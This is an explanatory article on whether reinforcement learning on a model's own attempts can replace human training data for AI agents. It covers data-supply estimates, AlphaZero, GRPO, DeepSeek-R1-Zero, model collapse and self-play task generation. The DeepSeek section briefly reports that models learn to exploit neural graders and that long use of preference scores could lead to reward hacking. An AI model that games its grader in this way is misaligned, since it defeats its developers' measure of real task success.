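# Does reinforcement learning on self-generated data remove the training-data bottleneck for AI agents?

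## The shortage of human data and the proposal to replace it with experience

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of mostly human writing, from which it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The result is called the base model. All later training is called post-training, which includes both imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Many companies now run such models as agents, which act over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a search engine.

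Human text is finite, and very little of it records the steps someone took to complete a long task on a computer. Reinforcement learning seems to avoid both problems because the model generates the material it trains on. Some forecasters therefore expect the shortage of human data to stop mattering for agents. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "data" means.

### How much human text there is

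Pretraining doesn't require people to label data, because the model learns to predict the next word in existing text, and the text itself contains the right answer. Developers could therefore scale it up by collecting more text, and larger training runs need more of it. A widely used rule is that a run makes the best use of its computing power with about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The best amount of text for a run of C operations is therefore D = √(20C/6) tokens, so a run with 100 times as many operations needs ten times as much text.

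The usual estimate of the supply of human text comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

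The full paper, whose first version Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) posted under the same title, makes a rough estimate of the stock of web text from the size of Google's index. The index holds some 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. After simulating the uncertainty in each figure, the researchers arrive at roughly 510 trillion tokens. They then correct this total for quality and repetition. Much web text is worthless for training, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model. But a model can go through the same text several times and still learn from it, which they treat as multiplying the stock by up to five. After both corrections, the estimate is still not far from 510 trillion tokens.

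The dates also depend on assumptions about demand. In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years, which gives the median forecast of 2028. The forecast also assumes that people will keep writing at about the usual pace. That assumption looks safe, since Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding 70 trillion words in a year would take ten million people typing eight hours a day and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

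The assumption that developers follow the 20-token rule is shakier, since they often don't. A model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run, so a company with many customers may prefer to train a small model on far more text than the rule prescribes. Meta trained Llama 3-70B with about ten times the prescribed ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all developers used five times the prescribed ratio, the stock would be fully in use by 2027, and at a hundred times the ratio, by 2025.

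In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date four years later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections of books and papers, and that repeating data during training does little harm. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gave an earlier forecast, in which general-purpose public text might plausibly run out before 2027, although data of all kinds together should last until 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them turns out to help. According to The Living Library's summary, Stanford's 2026 AI Index still repeats the 2026–2032 window, and adds that synthetic data (text that models write) has not yet proved a full substitute for human text in pretraining.

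The supply of text varies widely by kind. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the government in Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The large-model race enters its second half"), notes that public data on medicine, law and precision manufacturing is scarce. Developers have also started looking for text outside the web. In July 2026, AI companies were ordering used books in batches of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books").

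Progress would not stop as soon as the stock was used up, because developers could keep enlarging the model while holding the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Even if companies could get at this text, which would gravely breach their users' privacy, it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

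### Five things that can run short

All of these figures count text. Training an agent takes other things besides, and they can be scarce when text is abundant.

The web has plenty of material on filing expense reports, including accounting textbooks, tax rules, software vendors' help pages and forum posts about receipts that won't upload. A model trained on all this can explain what a per diem is and what a cost centre is for. But the web lacks records of employees filing the reports. One employee might spend twenty minutes opening the form, picking the wrong project code, getting an error because that month's accounts had already closed, going back, converting a hotel bill from Swiss francs, attaching the receipts and pressing submit. Nobody writes these steps down, and although the software may keep a log, it stays inside the company and usually holds the finished entry without the screens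 the employee saw or the reason for each click.

So there may be millions of tokens about expense reports but almost no demonstrations of filing one. To practise on its own, a model needs three more things.

| What can be scarce | What it is | For the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Text that carries knowledge | Writing from which a model picks up language, facts and concepts | Tax rules, help pages, the company's travel policy |
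| Demonstrations | Records of somebody doing multi-step work, action by action | A recording of every screen, click and keystroke |
| Tasks | Instructions to reach a goal in some environment, each with a way to score the result | "File the March trip from these four receipts" |
| Environments | The settings in which an agent acts, with the actions they allow | A copy of the software, with invented employees, that resets after each attempt |
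| Graders | Whatever scores a complete attempt | A script that compares the submitted entry with the correct one |

A company may have plenty of one of these and little of another. For example, it may well have a test copy of its expense software, which makes a decent environment, but no set of tasks to go with it. Tasks are easy to think up, but grading them can be harder. A script will catch a wrong total, but whether a €140 dinner with a client was allowable depends on the travel policy and perhaps on who the client was, so someone who knows the policy has to decide that before the script can check it.

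Money helps with some of these shortages more than with others. Paying people to write general text for pretraining is infeasible at the scale required, but Villalobos and colleagues say that paying for small amounts of certain types of data may be worthwhile, and demonstrations seem a natural candidate. A firm could pay a few hundred clerks to record themselves, but the recordings would cover only the versions of the software those clerks used, and the next product would need new recordings.

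### Learning from a record and learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy. Given the instruction, the current screen and everything done so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the tokens it generates spell out an action, such as a click or a typed command. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. The reward is the number that a grader gives the rollout, for instance 1 for a correct expense report and 0 for anything else.

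The policy gives action a in situation s a probability p(a|s). Imitation uses a record of what a person did in each situation, and adjusts the model to raise log p(a|s) for every pair in the record. Reinforcement learning instead uses self-generated data, the model's own rollouts. Training raises the average reward over these rollouts by making actions from high-scoring attempts more probable and actions from low-scoring attempts less probable.

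Imitation requires recordings of people doing the work, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a person or program that can check whether the work has been done. For many jobs, that is much easier to provide. Practice also covers situations that demonstrations leave out. Competent clerks rarely click the wrong button, so recordings of them contain little about recovering from a wrong click. A model that practises will make many such mistakes, and if it recovers in some attempts and scores well, it learns to recover.

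The drawback is that a score carries little information. A demonstration provides information at every step, whereas a reward may be a single number at the end of two hundred actions, with no indication of which of them mattered. If every rollout fails, all the scores are the same, and training has no basis for favoring one rollout over another. Reinforcement learning can only build on success that happens at least occasionally, so it depends heavily on what the model can do beforehand.

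### AlphaZero and what games supply for free

AlphaGo Zero is a famous case of a program that started with no ability at all. Its developer, the AI company DeepMind, had first taught an earlier Go program, AlphaGo, from databases of games, but AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. In self-play, a program provides its own challenges, alone or through copies of itself, here by playing both sides of the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a more general program, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

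AlphaZero is a neural network joined to a search procedure. For any position the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of how the game will end. At the start its weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. Before each move the program looks ahead through 800 simulated lines of play, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability or a good outcome and which the search has not yet tried much. How often the search chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is normally a better guide than p because it has looked at what happens next. The program picks its moves from π until the game is over, and the rules then fix the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

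(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term makes v a better forecast of the result, and the last keeps the weights from growing large. The middle term trains the network to imitate demonstrations by raising the log-probability of their moves, just as training on human records would, but AlphaZero generates these demonstrations with its own search. A better network makes the search better, so the demonstrations improve as the network does.

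AlphaZero learned quickly but used a lot of hardware, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and 64 training the network. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after 4 hours of training. It passed Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee, a version of the Go program AlphaGo, in 8 hours. Full training used 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The trained program lost no games in a hundred-game match against Stockfish. It also discovered by itself each of the twelve chess openings that people play most.

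According to Silver and colleagues, people still supplied the rules, a way of representing the board and the moves as input and output, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much the program experiments), and a cap on the length of games, but no games played by people.

Two features of board games made this possible. The rules are a perfect simulator (the "environment" in the table), since they give the exact position after any move and a program can apply them many millions of times with little computation. They are also a perfect scorer (the "grader"), since they settle beyond dispute who has won. The task itself never changed, but it kept getting harder because the opponent was always exactly as strong as the learner. Under those conditions, a program doesn't need demonstrations or text.

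Expense software offers neither feature. No short rulebook gives the next screen after every click, so someone has to build and maintain a working copy of the software. The score is only as good as the script that computes it. Random play in chess also finishes games, some of which end in a win for one side, so even a model with random weights has something to learn from, whereas random clicking will almost never file a correct expense report.

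### The proposal, and the case against it

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in April 2025 that agents based on language models should likewise learn from experience, the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they write that the most useful human data has already been used for training or soon will be. They also argue that even with unlimited text, an agent that only imitates could not discover a new theorem or drug, because these are by definition not in the human record. In their view, a fixed method of generating synthetic data is not enough either, because a strong enough agent outgrows it. Experience avoids this problem because it improves along with the agent.

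Much of the essay is about how to reward agents. If a human expert rates an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can never discover a good plan that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, tensile strength for one that designs materials, or resting heart rate and hours of sleep for a health assistant. They address the objection that game-playing programs never progressed from closed problems with a single precise reward to open-ended ones. They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network, which would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's stated goal. The user's feedback would correct it over time, so a small amount of human data would steer a large amount of practice.

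They cite AlphaProof as evidence. This DeepMind system writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company based on the idea, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

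AlphaProof is an impressive example but a favorable one, because a proof checker provides a perfect simulator and a perfect score, making formal mathematics one of the kinds of intellectual work most like chess. Villalobos and colleagues had noted that synthetic data in general showed promise in mathematics, programming and games, where checking an answer is relatively easy, but that it was unclear whether the benefit would carry over to areas where checking is hard. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* raises a similar objection to the essay, observing that models trained to reason had become much stronger at mathematics without necessarily doing better on knowledge or creative work. Silver and Sutton also based the essay partly on the claim that progress from human data was demonstrably slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining figures from late 2026 suggest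 otherwise.

The opposing position holds that an agent depends on its pretraining however much it practises. A mild form of this is hard to deny. A language model starting on the expense software can already read English, recognise a date field and classify a hotel bill as lodging. It learned all of that from human text, which is why some of its first attempts succeed at all. AlphaProof also contained a pretrained language model. Silver and Sutton don't really dispute this; they speak of building on today's foundations.

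The strong form of the claim, which is the contested one, holds that pretraining sets an upper limit on an agent's abilities as well as a starting point. Epoch AI gives the reasoning that a language model can only generate data that reflects what it has already learned, and important abilities may lie outside that. The same passage partly answers this argument by noting that synthetic data can draw on more than the model. An environment is one such source. When the expense software rejects a date, the error message is information that the model did not write and may not have been able to predict. AlphaZero shows that human data need not set any upper limit if the environment and grader are good enough, but it does not show that agents working in ordinary software will ever have an environment and a grader that good.

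According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made data and produced trillions of tokens of the model's own attempts, a ratio of roughly a hundred thousand to one. The human data consisted of tasks and the means to grade them, and the model had already been through pretraining, so the ratio doesn't show that the data bottleneck is gone. The model's attempts mainly replaced worked solutions, the equivalent of demonstrations. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the five shortages reinforcement learning relieves: text that carries knowledge, demonstrations, tasks, environments or graders.

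## How an agent's own attempts become a training signal

The best-known method for training a language model on its own attempts is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics and then used for R1. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward the model will get, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the prediction, so it doesn't need the second network.

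### One training step

Suppose the task is the expense report for the March trip. The agent attempts it eight times, starting from the same screen. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the eight rollouts differ. In one it chooses the wrong project code, and in another it forgets to convert the hotel bill. A script compares each submitted entry with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two rollouts succeed.

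The training program then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the two successful rollouts more probable and every token of the six failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The model generates its next rollouts with the new weights.

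Two restraints keep one step from changing the model too much. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and a the advantage. GRPO maximizes the smaller of ρa and clip(ρ)a, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than the fraction ε, moving it further doesn't increase this quantity. The usual version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

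Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, while each failure gets only −0.13. GRPO also needs more attempts per task than older methods because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with others at the same task.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent spent ten actions in the wrong menu before filing a correct report, training makes those ten actions more probable too. Pointless actions also occur in failed rollouts, where training makes them less probable, so the error mostly averages out, but only over many rollouts.

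### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the experiment that made the method famous. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the imitation stage that normally comes first. At each step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 rollouts. Fixed rules determined the rewards. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran code written for programming problems against test cases. Answers also earned an equally weighted reward for separating the reasoning from the final answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

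Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model also began writing much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried alternative approaches, without having been given examples of this. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

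The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows that reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations on a large scale, given a pretrained model and questions whose answers can be graded. Its rollouts were written answers, whereas an agent's rollout may include hundreds of commands and their output. GRPO treats both the same way, but an agent's rollouts take longer to generate and need an environment to run in.

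R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek brought back some imitation when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it meant people to use. It first trained the model on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at the tasks. DeepSeek then trained it on selected examples again, this time including writing and other general work. A last round of reinforcement learning added graders for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another DeepSeek model, rather than people, had compared. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

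### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight expense reports fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't move. The same happens if all eight succeed. Only a mixed group provides a signal, and for a task with pass rate p and G independent rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 16 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 rollouts |
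|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 25% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

A developer can compensate for a low pass rate with larger groups, but the compute required rises quickly. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, a group would need nearly 1,300 rollouts for the same chance.

In early 2026 Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI with 18 people who build training environments for AI companies or buy them. Several gave similar numbers, wanting a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, perhaps because of a bug, unless another person has solved it blind. Even so, one interviewee suggested including some tasks at 0% along with others at 5% and 30%, since practice on the easier ones may make the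 hardest solvable. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

A task that is useful to a model this month may therefore be too easy for it next month, and the same task may be too hard for a weaker model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which went through a stage of reinforcement learning on fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover many subjects. Finding such questions requires running the model on a much larger pool, so the method used less data but more computing.

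Something other than reinforcement learning must first raise the pass rate above zero. Pretraining does much of this, but the web has few demonstrations, so developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behavior they want. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the purpose of mid-training as getting the model to the point where some rollouts succeed, so that reinforcement learning has only a short distance to cover. Developers therefore still need demonstrations, though the shortage is less severe. Models can generate some of them, since developers also reuse successful rollouts as mid-training examples, according to Barber and Denain.

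### Selection, and what happens without it

Training a model on its own output sounds circular, and without a score it is. Suppose the agent produces a thousand rollouts and then imitates them all equally. On average its probabilities won't change, because each action already appears in the sample about as often as the model's probabilities imply. In symbols, if p(y) is the probability of rollout y, the average of the gradient ∇log p(y) over the model's own rollouts is

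Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1.

Any change that does occur is due to chance, and it tends to remove rare methods. A method that the agent uses once in 5,000 attempts has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model trained to imitate a sample without the method will use it even less, and may stop using it altogether after a few rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses the standard term "model collapse" for the loss of quality that results from repeatedly training models on synthetic data alone.

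Scoring the attempts makes the process informative. GRPO multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the average gradient is no longer zero and points towards higher reward. Suppose an agent that files expense reports has a 2% pass rate and makes a thousand attempts. About twenty will work, and those twenty are a far better guide to the task than the agent's typical output. The agent wrote all thousand, but it needed the grader to tell which twenty to keep.

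Studies of synthetic data support the distinction, though mostly in settings simpler than an agent's. *Escaping Model Collapse* analyzes linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to data and then generates data for its successor. Filtering that data with an outside check can improve the next model, depending on the number of samples and on how strict and how biased the check is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and in some cases better than training on the full human-written dataset.

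Selection can also cause collapse if the criterion is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that when the checker has access to only a small, unrepresentative part of the data, the samples it approves become less and less diverse. Reinforcement learning narrows a model's behavior somewhat even with a good grader. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a Qwen base model's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about one in eight answers after training used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

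In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on different mixes of real and synthetic material. Performance fell 5% below the level reached with real material alone once synthetic rollouts outnumbered real ones by about 1.4 to 1. The same drop occurred at 3.4 to 1 for synthetic tasks and 9.4 to 1 for synthetic environments. He and colleagues attribute the difference to outside checks. An environment written as code has to run, so an interpreter tests it at every step, whereas a rollout sampled from a model can repeat that model's biases.

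### At most one bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. At pass rate p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward gives an average of 1 bit of information per attempt at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.14 bits at 2% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%, however long the rollout is.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much information models gain from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Most tokens are partly predictable from context, so Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a score worth at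 most one bit, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at the hardest agent tasks models could do in 2025 took around a million tokens. Reinforcement learning on those tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing, and even less as tasks get longer.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model almost nothing when its pass rate is very low. A model that reads the correct answer in a text gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer, so it learns most from text when it was least likely to be right. An untrained model completing "The sky is" would have to try about 100,000 words to find "blue" by trial and error, whereas one line of text supplies the word. Patel also argues that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes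 about the same amount of computing. If so, most of the computing goes into raising the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and scores in that range provide almost no information. They are also erratic, because most batches contain no success and an occasional batch contains one that dominates the update.

In an October 2025 interview on the same podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued more bluntly that reinforcement learning is terrible but everything else is much worse.

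Yet reinforcement learning works, as R1-Zero shows. Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits a model's breadth more than its depth. Reinforcement learning can make a program superhuman at one thing, as DeepMind's game-playing programs showed, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Pretraining on text about everything improved thousands of skills that nobody was targeting. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned gains as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

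One way to get more information out of each rollout is to give partial credit, for instance for choosing the right project code and attaching the receipts even if the total is wrong. Another is to use a version of GRPO that scores intermediate steps and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow it. He et al. found that giving agents at least three checkable signals along the way helped as much as running 1.4 to 2.1 times as many rollouts. That gain is useful but tiny compared with a millionfold gap, and somebody has to write the extra checks. Ord similarly notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but a model might extract only a few useful ones.

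Self-distillation uses information that the environment already provides. When a program crashes, the error message may report a division by zero on line 73, and ordinary GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead show the model the error message and recompute the probability of every token in its original attempt. The advantage of each token is

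log p(token | task, feedback) − log p(token | task),

so tokens that look like mistakes in hindsight become less probable and the rest stay much as they were. If the environment gives no message, a successful rollout from the same group can take its place. The model doesn't have to generate any extra text, because it only re-reads what it has written.

The method brought Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, to 48.8% on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It was also applied, one at a time, to problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success, and it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. A model can therefore learn from error messages before its first success, which it can't do from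 GRPO's pass-or-fail scores. On biology questions, however, GRPO was ahead by 59.9% to 56.8% after five hours of training.

Self-distillation may work less well on long tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that the usual implementation drops the part of the gradient that connects an early choice with its later consequences, so training can settle on an inferior policy even in a two-step problem. An agent needs that connection to learn that an error on the fifteenth screen came from picking the wrong project code on the first.

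Millidge's more fundamental reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the bits in pretraining help a model predict wording that has nothing to do with any task. A score concerns only whether the task succeeded, so nearly all of it is relevant. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within ten steps, and that imitating a model's own successful rollouts works less well. Imitation provides a signal at every token, so it would win easily if only the number of bits mattered. Ord and Patel had both conceded part of this. Ord noted that knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use, and Patel wrote that text may contain instructions for a task but not the thinking people use to notice and correct a mistake.

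Millidge calls the essay speculative, but its main argument seems right, and it doesn't remove the information limit. A few well-chosen bits can turn a model that sometimes files a correct report into one that nearly always does, but they can't teach it English or much else that it doesn't already know. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a forty-page travel policy with 500 tokens a page contains 60,000 bits, so an agent would need at least 60,000 rollouts to learn its text from pass-or-fail scores, unless the environment lets it read the document. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor substitute for text that carries knowledge, even where it is a good substitute for demonstrations.

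### What more computing buys

Rollouts are limited only by computing, so it matters how far a model improves if a developer simply keeps generating them. The largest public study of this is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping back 1,000 of them to measure progress. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computing C:

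R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run gets 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times, after which further practice adds almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the next 50,000 closely followed its forecast.

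Some changes to the recipe raised the performance ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because rounding differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them had been distorting the updates. Larger batches and a different rule for limiting the size of updates also helped. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but eventually led to better performance. A much larger model had a higher ceiling still, and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the compute.

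Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to normalize advantages, how to average over rollouts, and whether to generate new rollouts while training on old ones. With the total number of rollouts per step fixed, it made little difference whether the model made 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. The choices don't divide cleanly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed, though. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in their best recipe, most of the variants had about the same ceiling and differed in how quickly they approached it.

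The ceiling applies to one model practicing repeatedly on one collection of problems, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain from new ones. It is also unclear whether performance always levels off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter base model, and could barely tell them apart. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened out. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well up to about twice the original compute, but were much less reliable on programming and planning. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments.

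Even if performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing as the last. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published results, that reinforcement learning must increase 10,000-fold to match the improvement a model gets from using 100 times as much computing when it answers. Increases of that size were possible at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used only 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining.

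These studies mostly concern mathematics, but He and colleagues trained agents to fix software, use websites and operate apps, as well as to solve mathematics problems with a programming tool. Starting from base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, they separately varied the numbers of environments, tasks and rollouts per task. They measured the error as L = −log(pass rate) and fitted L = L_min + K·D^(−α) for each input, where D is the amount of the input and a larger α means that adding more of it helps more. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the error that more environments could remove. The equivalent figures are about 16% for tasks and about 7% for rollouts.

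The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task. The inputs also depend on each other, because adding tasks to a small set of environments brought almost no improvement. In a final test with a 14-billion-parameter model, dividing the budget according to these curves gave a pass rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when almost all of the same budget went to extra rollouts. He and colleagues haven't tested this on the largest models, where the numbers may well differ. But if the order holds there too, agents gain least from more attempts at the same tasks, which are what reinforcement learning supplies most easily.

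## How models write their own practice tasks

New tasks help an agent more than extra attempts at old ones, as He and colleagues found, but somebody has to write the new tasks. For the expense software, a person has to invent a trip, make up the receipts, work out the correct entry and check that the software accepts it. Several research groups have therefore had the model write the tasks as well as attempt them.

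In this kind of self-play, the model writes a task as the proposer, then attempts it several times as the solver. A grader scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates both roles. Some systems use one set of weights for both roles, with different instructions for each, while others train two separate copies of the model.

The proposer's reward is harder to define than the solver's, which depends only on whether an attempt succeeds. If the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible tasks, such as filing an expense claim for a hotel stay without a bill, and if it were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded, it would write trivial ones, such as opening a menu. Neither kind of task teaches the solver anything, because GRPO needs a group of rollouts with mixed results. The usual solution is a learnability reward, which depends on the solver's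 pass rate and is zero or negative when every attempt has the same result. As the solver improves, old tasks stop earning a reward and the proposer has to find harder ones.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built this loop around short Python programs. Every task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this set and has to supply the rest. For example, a program might double each number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12.

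| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3] | The output, 12 |
| Abduction | The program and 12 | Any input that gives 12, such as [6] or [2, 4] |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also gives the right outputs for inputs it hasn't seen |

For the first two types, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the proposer can create tasks that it couldn't solve itself. The system discards any program that crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could damage the computer, or gives a different output when run again. The interpreter also grades the solver's answers.

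The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s for each task, where s is the solver's pass rate, but gets nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. It therefore earns the most from tasks that the solver gets right only occasionally. To encourage variety, its prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and instructions to write something different. The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

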